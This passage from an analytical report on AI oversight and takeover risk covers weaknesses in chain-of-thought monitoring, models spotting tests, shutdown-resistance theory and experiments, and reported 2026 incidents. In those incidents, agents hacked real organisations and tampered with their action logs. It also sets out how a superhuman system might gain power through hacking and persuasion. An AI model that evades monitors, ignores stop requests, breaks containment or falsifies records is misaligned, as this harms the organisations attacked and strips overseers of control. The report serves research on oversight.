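Other results were better. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage the company's systems in a simulation, a monitor designed for that test caught almost every attempt if it could read everything. But a monitor in normal use has to raise fewer false alarms than one built for a test, because someone must deal with them. If it wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless tasks, it raises 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the highest priority, the level that would have alerted the company's security team immediately.

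OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning in unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models. OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra's lower monitorability is therefore evidence about what a misaligned system could conceal, but much weaker evidence that Astra is misaligned.

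Ordinary progress in AI seems to be making models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better initial training and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* also reported, based on AISI's own tests, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening.

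Competition could make monitoring harder. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a model repeatedly, so the model can do more thinking between written words. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no one could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

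More information doesn't always help a monitor. Exame describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. Perhaps the overseen model gave plausible excuses that the monitor believed. OpenAI hasn't explained the result or published the number of cases, so the finding may not hold more generally, and researchers have found other cases where reading the reasoning helped.

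AISI also warned that models from the same family might have the same blind spots. Two monitors that each miss 20% of violations would together miss only 4% if their errors were independent. If their blind spots were identical, they would together miss 20%, and adding a third monitor of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Systems that recognise tests

Auditors also test models before release, but a model may realise that it is being tested. When OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of attempts, and Sol's did in 2.8%. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used more obviously artificial scenarios and found rates of 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about whether the model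 was aligned.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does not show that it changed its behaviour. In the coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it knew about the test. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

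The same limitation affects any attempt to track test awareness over time. If the next model mentioned tests half as often, it might be worse at recognising them, or it might recognise them just as well and say so less often. Exame reports that in a later OpenAI study of six models, suspicion of a test appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work. A model that suspects a test much more often during tests than in real work can tell the two apart to some extent, which would be enough for it to behave differently when tested.

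A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. In a simulation by AISI, Astra had to solve very difficult cybersecurity problems, and in 60 of 499 runs it attacked software projects outside the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked because it thought nobody would be harmed. That would make the result less worrying, but only if Astra could reliably recognise a simulation. In earlier incidents, models from other companies mistook part of a real environment for a simulation and then did things they weren't allowed to do.

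### The oversight gap in automated research

As AI does more of the research, people have more to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper also distinguishes what a company could oversee from what it does oversee. A company might have excellent monitoring tools but not use them because they cost too much or delay a release.

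Automating research can increase the need for oversight. AI systems that do research produce more code and experiments each day than people do, and they may make more mistakes or learn to cheat on their tasks. Each decision to train a new model also matters more when progress is fast, because the jumps in capability are larger.

Automating research could increase or reduce a company's capacity for oversight. Besides the loss of expertise discussed earlier, the company may employ fewer people, and they may struggle to understand results that use unfamiliar mathematics. But automation also frees people from routine work, which gives them time for oversight unless the company asks them to improve capabilities instead. AI can also help check the work, and it leaves far more detailed records than human researchers do, because a company can record everything an AI system does, while few people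 would accept such monitoring from an employer.

A company could improve its oversight and still miss more serious faults. Suppose its staff make 1,000 changes to its code each week and carefully review 500 of them. One change in 100 contains a serious fault, so about five faults go unreviewed. The company then automates the work with AI, which makes 10,000 changes a week, and better tools let the company review 2,500 of them. The AI also makes fewer mistakes than people did, with a serious fault in only one change in 500. About 15 faults now go unreviewed each week, even though the company reviews five times as many changes and each change is less likely to contain a fault.

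The company might still catch most of the faults if the tools could identify the riskiest quarter of the changes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often AI tries to subvert its instructions, and how many faults reviewers miss. Companies could estimate the number of missed faults by re-examining a sample of approved work much more carefully.

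A company that relies on AI to monitor other AI also has to check the AI doing the monitoring. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI. It warns that people may therefore find it hard to understand and verify the oversight system itself.

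### How much an explosion adds

These difficulties can all arise without an intelligence explosion, since Astra was harder to monitor than Sol after one ordinary generation of progress. The additional danger from an explosion depends on whether it leaves people less able to oversee each generation.

Engels and colleagues point out that control may fail if oversight contests happen often enough. With a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of having kept control falls to half after about 69 contests. That would take nearly six years at one contest a month, and about seven months at ten a month. But if reaching a given level of capability takes 69 contests at either rate, the total risk is the same and only comes sooner at the faster rate. Greater speed raises the total risk if it makes individual contests harder for the overseers to win.

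It could do so by leaving less time to validate each new overseer. Careful validation can take months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this for three months and found substantial problems. They also noted that developers were working to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumed the model lacked. Such a conclusion can therefore go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's finding about control over written reasoning did within six months. At ten times the pace of development, that finding would have lasted less than three weeks.

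The formula for the contests can be used to estimate roughly how much faster progress weakens oversight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general ability rises by 10 points a month and people need four months to validate an overseer. The newest overseer they trust is then 40 points behind the newest system. If the task favours the overseer by 400 points, the overseer wins about 89% of the time. If progress is ten times faster and validation still takes four months, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins only 50% of the time. The task and the overseer's quality at approval are the same in both cases. The overseer wins less often because faster progress has widened the capability gap between two AI systems that would otherwise be almost equal.

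Developers might respond by using a newer overseer before they had finished validating it. A trustworthy overseer as capable as the system it watched would win about 91% of the time. If an untrustworthy one always lets a dangerous system through, the newer overseer is the better choice only when the chance that it is untrustworthy is below about 2% at the slow pace, or below 45% at the fast pace. An explosion could therefore give even careful developers a good reason to rely on overseers they had hardly examined.

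In this example, people could restore the original odds by validating each overseer in twelve days instead of four months. AI could probably do much of that work, particularly running tests or reading code. But some faults appear only after months of use, and people would have to trust the AI that did the validation. People could instead wait four months before running the next system, if nobody else was willing to run one sooner.

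## Whether humans could correct, contain or switch off such a system

Noticing that a system is dangerous helps only if people can then change its goals, limit what it can reach, or stop it.

To change a system's goals, people need to know what is wrong and have a training method that removes the fault instead of teaching the system to hide it. The system must also be unable or unwilling to fake the change. Containment doesn't depend on the system's goals, but people have to close every way out, and the system must not find one they missed or persuade somebody to open one. Stopping a system takes the least understanding because people needn't know what it wants, but they have to reach every copy and be willing to manage without the system. *Human Control* (2023) treats shutdown as the simplest case of correction, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist anything else.

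Today's simplest systems are easy to switch off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't stop them if it did. To resist, a system needs both the means and a motive. *The shutdown problem: incomplete preferences as a solution* argues that denying agents the means would be hard and would take away the web browsers and channels for talking to people that make them useful. Much of the theoretical work therefore focuses on the motive.

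### Why a system might interfere with its off switch

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues had set more conditions in 2015, which Thorstad (2026) lists in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Their "corrigible" agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, or even helps them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it evolves. The last condition matters most in an intelligence explosion, because a system could accept its own shutdown and still build a successor that wouldn't.

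Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent its being pressed or try to cause a press. Suppose the chance of a press is 30% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, leaving the button alone is worth 8.2 to it, preventing a press 9.4 and causing one 4.6. If we swap the two values, causing a press becomes the best choice. So developers can't solve the problem by making shutdown attractive, because the agent might then alarm people on purpose to get them to press the button. The theorem doesn't require numerical values like these, only modest conditions, such as that the agent thinks one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of the outcome it favors.

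The second theorem suggests that a useful agent would rarely be indifferent to the button, even if developers tried to make it so. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it values three facts in a short run exactly as much as two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or not pressed.

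By the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later, so the time and effort of interfering are less likely to deter a patient agent. In Thornley's example, an agent forgoes discovering 50 facts at the first step so that it can avoid shutdown and discover 101 at the second. An agent too impatient to make any such trade would be nearly useless.

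The natural remedy is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that developers could be confident that this had worked. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button, mislead the person about to press the real one, or create versions of itself that don't respond to it. Its dislike might also be strong enough to restrain it in every training situation but too weak when it later has much more to gain by interfering. Greater capability makes both problems worse, because a superhuman system could find more methods that nobody had trained against and would have more to gain from them.

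Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the effect of the shutdown request on the agent. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that receives an urgent request to shut down learns that people think something terrible may happen if it continues, which gives it a reason to comply if it cares about what they want. Thorstad accepts that an agent might sometimes disobey, as his dog does, but argues that the theorem leads to catastrophe only if one also assumes that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or hardly cares about them.

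Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't supply this premise. But people want an off switch mainly for the case where the premise is true. If a system cares enough about human wishes to stop when asked, its training has largely worked, and the off switch only has to correct its mistakes. If training has failed badly, the system may lack the reason to comply that he describes. As a safeguard, a request to stop is therefore much less independent of training than it looks.

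### Removing the motive

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer five facts to four if both runs were short or both were long, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short run and one long run.

Having no preference between two runs is different from finding them equally good. Someone who can't choose between careers as a doctor and a musician may still be unable to choose after the doctor's salary rises by a pound. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra pound would have decided it. Thornley's second theorem assumes that agents have no such gaps in their preferences. The proposal creates these gaps, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent with them has no reason to give up anything to make its run longer or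 shorter.

Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents in this way. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can move onto a button that delays their shutdown. They learned to choose between short and long runs almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad thinks this approach sacrifices a lot of performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long run a hundred, an agent that chooses at random averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets a hundred.

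Some of that loss is intended, because the developers want the agent to give up coins rather than delay its shutdown. The loss is a drawback when running longer would be harmless, such as when a robot has to recharge to finish its work. The larger uncertainty is whether training that works on a grid would work on a system that understands the world and can build other systems.

### What current models do when someone tells them to stop

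In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and tested how seven models responded. The models could check whether a request came from the operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% on any set.

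The models gave mostly mundane reasons, such as that the request to stop looked suspicious or that they wanted to finish the task. One model, warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Some confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway. This behavior doesn't require a desire to survive, but a system that ignores shutdown requests to finish its work is still hard to stop.

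When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23%. They also hid 32 false shutdown requests in files the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, and Qwen stopped for none. An attacker can easily disable a model that obeys anyone's order to stop, so the right behaviour depends on knowing who is asking.

An earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, gave more alarming results. Thirteen models worked through mathematics problems until a message warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining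 how to comply. The experiments don't show a clear trend with capability, since the strongest models did worst in one and some of the strongest did best in the other. They also test only whether a model obeys a request, not whether it could stop somebody from cutting off its power.

### What computability theory proves

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) argues that containment is impossible in principle. The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program. If one could, a program could apply it to its own code and make the answer wrong, by running forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop and stopping if the procedure predicted that it would run forever.

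No checker can always tell whether a program will harm people. If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any program T finishes. The method would be to write a second program that runs T in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something harmful. The second program would cause harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether T finishes. But no procedure can determine this for every T.

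The proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program. People can still tell whether some particular programs are harmful. For example, a program that adds two numbers, prints the answer and stops is harmless. A more cautious checker could block every program it couldn't prove safe, but it would also block many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because they require a control strategy to let harmless programs run.

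*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should build systems to be provably safe from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards. One of its designs passes each output through a judge, which replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. This works for any system that is certain to finish computing, which developers can guarantee by stopping the system after a fixed number of steps. The hard part is writing a judge that recognises every harmful output. Human overseers face much the same difficulty when they review a fifteen-year plan for a power grid.

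Alfonseca and colleagues reply that programs simple enough to verify couldn't help with epidemics or climate change. That may well be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also applies to ordinary software. As they point out, nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that people would be as confident about using a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system could do rather than the halting problem. The proof is therefore little help in comparing a superhuman system with a weaker one.

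### How containment failed in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents joined the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Chan and colleagues add that the agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

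The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and nine days after the attack began.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The delay suggests that a breach can go unreported for months, though Anthropic may have known about some of the breaches earlier.

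Britain's AI Security Institute ran its tests entirely in simulation, so the testers could see every attack and nothing real was at risk. A clearer ban on using the internet prevented nearly all of Astra's attacks on outside targets. But developers want containment that works even if a system ignores its instructions, which a ban alone can't provide.

In all of these cases, the agents were working on tasks that people had given them. The cases show that current containment can fail against systems well below superhuman level, even when those systems have no plan to escape permanently. Some of the failures came from carelessness, such as Anthropic's misconfigured tests, and developers can fix these. A more capable system would exploit mistakes that are harder to find.

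### The pauses that followed

People did stop the systems. On 18 August OpenAI said it had taken a two-week break from training its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September, by OpenAI's account, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then announced a much wider pause. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 28 September the company had paused training of its most capable models. The August pauses had ended within weeks, but OpenAI said it would end the September one only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The monitoring simulation described earlier included a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which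 suggests that OpenAI has since resumed training, unless it trained that model before the pause.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, because two leading companies gave up weeks of work while rivals could continue. They are weaker evidence about what the companies would do if a pause had to last for years, or if nothing had visibly gone wrong. The pauses also don't show whether humans could overcome a system's resistance, because the companies were stopping training on their own computers and no system is known to have resisted the decision.

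### What a superhuman system would change

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists distributed systems, human dependence and the difficulty of detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. None of these prevented people from responding to the break-ins in 2026. People discovered the break-ins afterwards, but the damage was limited, the agents had not established themselves elsewhere, and nobody depended on the training that OpenAI and Anthropic paused.

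Late discovery was tolerable because the agents did little in the meantime that people couldn't repair. At today's pace, AI advances little in nine days. If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, AI would advance as much in those nine days as it now does in three months, and the company might already have used the system it should have been investigating to help train a successor. Faster progress would therefore make late discovery more dangerous even if the system were no better at hiding.

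Both the agents' aims and their capabilities limited the damage. A group whose only aim was to understand a scoring program had no reason to attack a power grid. A superhuman system with the same narrow aim might also do limited damage, but one with a broader aim could do far more before anyone noticed. This danger comes mostly from how capable the system is, so a slower rise to the same level wouldn't remove it.

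Copies outside the company would make shutdown much harder. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could persist as networks running outside their operators' computers. If people had a 99% chance of finding and stopping each copy, and each search were independent, they would stop all ten copies in a group of ten about 90% of the time. With a hundred copies they would succeed about 37% of the time, and with a thousand almost never. A single surviving copy might multiply again. Running a large model takes powerful computers, so owners of data centres could watch for copies. But they would have to cooperate, and some might not know what their customers were running.

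Even with complete physical control of an AI system, people could lose the option of stopping it if they came to depend on it. Society would probably come to depend on AI slowly, as in Christiano's account, but an AI company could become dependent much sooner. If AI did most of the company's research, wrote the monitoring software and checked the other systems for faults, the staff might need the suspect system to find out what was wrong with it.

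Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation alone doesn't make people powerless, since they may keep the right to decide and have a replacement available. For an AI company, that could mean keeping an older model it has good reason to trust and enough staff who can work without the newest one. The company could test whether this was enough by switching off its most capable systems for a week, before an incident forced it to, and seeing which work stopped.

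## Whether superhuman ability would bring power over the world

A misaligned system that had escaped from its developer's computers would still be far from ruling the world. In the invented figures given earlier, a superhuman system had a much better chance of success than a human-level one. That difference rests on the assumption that ability turns into power fairly reliably. Systems no cleverer than people might gain power because there were many of them or because people handed it to them, but a superhuman system might gain it starting with much less.

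### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that an intelligence explosion could give a single AI project a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Better research would let the leading project earn more money, buy more computers and design better weapons, so its lead in ability would also give it a lead in resources. It could then use those resources to increase its ability further or to sabotage its rivals.

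Rivals usually catch up by copying the leader. Bostrom thinks copying may become harder as the gap grows, because a rival that is too far behind cannot use what it learns. He compares such a rival to a racing cyclist who falls so far back that the riders in front no longer shelter him from the wind. An AI system might also keep secrets better than a human organisation, since its parts could all have the same goals and nobody could bribe them or hire them away.

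A fast rise in AI ability makes a single leader more likely. Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and found that the second country trailed the first by between one month and five years. If AI went from the human level to far beyond it in a few weeks, most leads of that size would let the first project complete the rise before the second began it. If the rise took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

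Even a year-long rise to superintelligence could leave one project clearly ahead if most of the progress came at the end. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to reach the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. When it finishes, a rival that started six months later is still three months away from having an AI that does most of the work of improving itself.

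This kind of lead would belong to the project, so a misaligned system would benefit only if it controlled the project or could secretly use what the project had. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on the book, Grace (2014) points out that AIs together could be far more capable than humanity without any one of them having a decisive advantage, because different people might control the copies.

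### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its rival when AI takes over its research and speeds it up tenfold. Four months later, the company has made 40 months of progress at today's rate. The rival has just reached the level at which the leader began to accelerate, so it is now 40 months behind.

This assumes that nothing speeds up the rival. If AI takes over the rival's research when the rival reaches that level, the rival will also move ten times faster from then on. The gap will still equal 40 months of progress at today's rate, but the rival will reach each of the leader's levels only four months later. If the acceleration comes from tools that both companies can use, they will speed up at the same time and the gap will be much smaller.

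| When the rival speeds up | How far behind it is after four months, at today's rate | Time it needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 months | 40 months |
| Four months after the leader | 40 months | 4 months |
| With the leader | 4 months | 12 days |

Daniel Kokotajlo at first overlooked how much shared progress matters. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he argued that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. He put Germany in 1939 about 400 Elo points above the world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 90% chance of winning. If progress became ten times faster, a three-year lead might be enough to take over the world, and if it became a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months might be enough. His Elo figures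 are guesses, as he more or less admits.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo corrected his earlier argument. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both at once, the distance between them grows only slightly, and the second car covers it in much less time. Similarly, if a company makes a tenth of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, its lead in time will shrink as public research speeds up. He still thinks that one company doing about 30% of the important research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage.

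In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the leading company's own AI systems would do much of the new research, and the company could keep the results to itself. A single leader is therefore more plausible in this case than if the whole economy sped up.

The rival might steal the leader's model, which may not be very hard, judging by Christiano's warning about security at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Kokotajlo doubts that theft would speed up as much as research, because spies would still be people working inside human institutions. If thieves succeeded once every six months while the leader moved ten times faster than today, then by the next theft the stolen model would be behind by 60 months of progress at today's pace. The rival would also need enough computers to run the stolen model. Theft would make a single winner less likely, but it would give more groups a dangerous system.

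Some people doubt that any one project could outgrow the rest of the world. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is "no one place to improve it". Language models have weakened this objection, since one training run can improve many skills at once.

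Christiano made a different objection in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A company that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to produce as much. One reader replied that a project could concentrate on a small part of the economy, such as the armed forces, or steal what it needed. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize the property of a company that became too dominant than to let it steal theirs. He accepted that a fast, unexpected jump in ability could change this.

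### What intelligence cannot do by itself

Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and build on them over generations. A person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean, while a genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day getting a pot of water. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people, and it still took years after John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time, joined it. We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to invent better weapons by itself than a whole society can.

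This is a good argument against the idea that one slightly superhuman system would quickly outdo humanity. It is a weaker argument against the idea that millions of systems would, if they had read most of what people have written and could pass on what they learn. Grace herself expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, but she notes that people might deny AI systems wages, legal rights and positions of trust, which are among the usual ways of turning ability into influence.

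Luuk separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, meaning the actions a system can carry out. Archimedes could not have discovered relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked the mathematics and experimental results that Einstein had. To cause a fast catastrophe, a system would need to have the necessary knowledge or get it quickly, and then gain control of something that can do enormous damage. It might find a poorly protected existing weapon, do the damage entirely through computers, or invent something new.

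Inventing something new would usually take longest. In drug research, making a promising molecule takes days or weeks, testing whether it is toxic takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A system with no concern for human safety could skip some of this testing, but it would still have to find out whether its invention worked. Luuk's model, in which tests take a fixed time however clever the agent is, applies best to this kind of work.

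His simulations also show why a large advantage in intelligence doesn't always mean fast progress. When useful ideas were easy to find, a superhuman agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. When three-quarters of the ideas were worthless, it finished 7.5 times as fast, mainly because the ordinary agent wasted more time. The superhuman agent itself needed 12 steps in the easy case and 13 in the hard one. The length of each step matters more than the ratio to people who have to respond, because they would have three months if 13 steps took a week each but only 13 minutes if they took a minute each.

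Some outcomes are also hard to predict. Grace doubts that even a very capable AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. If an error doubles every two days, making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate extends a useful forecast by only about twenty days. Wars and political crises may be similar, so a plan that depends on exactly how thousands of people will behave could fail however clever the planner is. But an AI wouldn't always need a long forecast, because it could sometimes react to events as they happen, as a driver does in traffic.

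A superhuman AI would also be constrained by its need for electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, all of which people currently supply. If it destroyed humanity before robots could take over that work, it would soon stop running. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman systems may not speed up technology very much if they have to wait for experiments and new supplies of specialised materials.

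An intelligence explosion in software wouldn't automatically speed up the construction of factories and robots. A system that became superhuman in six months might therefore have far fewer machines to take over than one that reached the same level after thirty years. That could make it harder for the system to take power, even if people had less time to respond.

### Skill against resources

In chess, greater skill can make up for a lack of resources, but only up to a point. The chess program Komodo was much stronger than the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and David Smerdon on equal terms. In 2016 it beat Nakamura 2.5–1.5 after giving him an advantage in each game, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. In 2020 it played six games without one of its knights against Smerdon, who was rated lower than Nakamura, and lost 5–1. With only a king left, it would lose to a beginner who had a queen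 and knew the standard checkmate.

A superhuman system that started with no money, weapons or allies would be at a serious disadvantage, like a chess player who starts with fewer pieces than the opponent. It isn't clear whether the disadvantage would be closer to missing a pawn or to having only a king. The comparison is also limited in an important way, because chess pieces cannot change sides, while a system in the real world could recruit people, hire them or deceive them into helping.

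Readers of *Superintelligence 7* discussed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Some objected that the Spaniards depended on disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could use local allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between human factions. That is a fair reply about allies, but it doesn't address the role of disease, and the Spaniards also arrived with weapons and bodies.

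Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the more intelligent side usually wins. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, reputation and allies also matter. Her evidence shows that moderate differences in intelligence often give little advantage among people who live under the same laws. It is less informative about a system that is much more intelligent than everyone and doesn't intend to obey those laws.

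### Persuasion, hacking and physical work

Persuasion could give a system the use of other people's money, passwords and authority. Grace imagines a world in which AI systems own nothing and can't vote, but speak so movingly about their own suffering that people are always at risk of handing them power. They are held back mostly because everyone knows what they want. She also suggests that people might soon learn to resist much more effective advertising. That would hinder a system that had to win over the public for years, but a system that needed only one engineer to give it access might succeed before people learned to resist.

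Luuk argues that organisations can limit the damage by requiring several people to approve important actions through separate channels. If a system can persuade 30% of officials to approve something dangerous, and three must approve it independently, the system will succeed less than 3% of the time. But if it can try a hundred similar organisations, it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule works much better if officials who refuse also warn the others.

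Hacking is probably more advanced as a route to power. The agents that broke into real systems at Hugging Face and three other organisations were far from superhuman. Astra's attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulation are weaker evidence, because staff on a real network can notice an attack and respond.

Luuk argues that to break into a system, a superintelligence would need enough access to exploit a flaw and would have to act before anyone stopped it. He is replying to people who expect it to find a way into anything because every complicated system has flaws. Requiring extra authorisation can slow an attack. In his digital simulation, this reduced a superhuman agent's advantage from 77 times to 18 times, compared with an agent that chose almost at random. He accepts that extra authorisation may not help when an attacker can bypass the controls and act at once, as with a financial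 transfer at machine speed. A physical key would help in some of these cases, because it can't be turned by hacking.

Hacking would probably matter most at first for a system that starts with no physical means. The system could use it to get more computers, money and private information, and to make itself harder to switch off. The system would need persuasion to get things done in the physical world, though perhaps not much, since people already do paid work for clients they have never met. Skill in laboratory science would matter later, once the system had someone to do the experiments.

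With these abilities, a superhuman system could plausibly gain considerable influence from a very weak position, but it doesn't follow that it could rule the world within days. While it needed people to run power stations and build chips, it would have to keep enough of them cooperating, which would give everyone else some chance to discover what was happening.

### Whether other AI systems would defend people

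In a 2007 talk quoted in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, Steve Omohundro suggested that people probably could not monitor AI systems that think faster than they do, but that AI systems could monitor one another. He hoped for a large society of people and AI systems in which everyone had an interest in enforcing the same laws.

A superhuman system would then face people with superhuman help. Grace points out that tools can close much of the gap between people and AI agents. In 2022, an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist from 2015, but hardly faster than a 2022 artist using an image generator. In some contests, both sides might improve and leave the balance unchanged, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

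The defending systems would need to be capable enough to recognise and stop an attack. They might not have to be quite as capable as the attacker, because they could start with far more computers, money and legal authority. But a defender that is behind by 40 months of progress at today's rate may not understand what the attacker is doing. Defenders also have to protect many targets. If they stop 99.9% of attacks and the attacker tries a thousand targets, it has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. That might be enough to steal a copy of an important program, though not to take over a country.

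Other companies' AI systems could be relied on to stop a misaligned one only if they were aligned themselves. But one company's failure to align its system may be a sign that others have failed too. Suppose there are ten leading systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that most of the systems are misaligned is less than one in 6,000. If one cause would make all ten fail together, the chance is 10%. Companies train their systems in similar ways and on much of the same text, so the real chance is probably in between.

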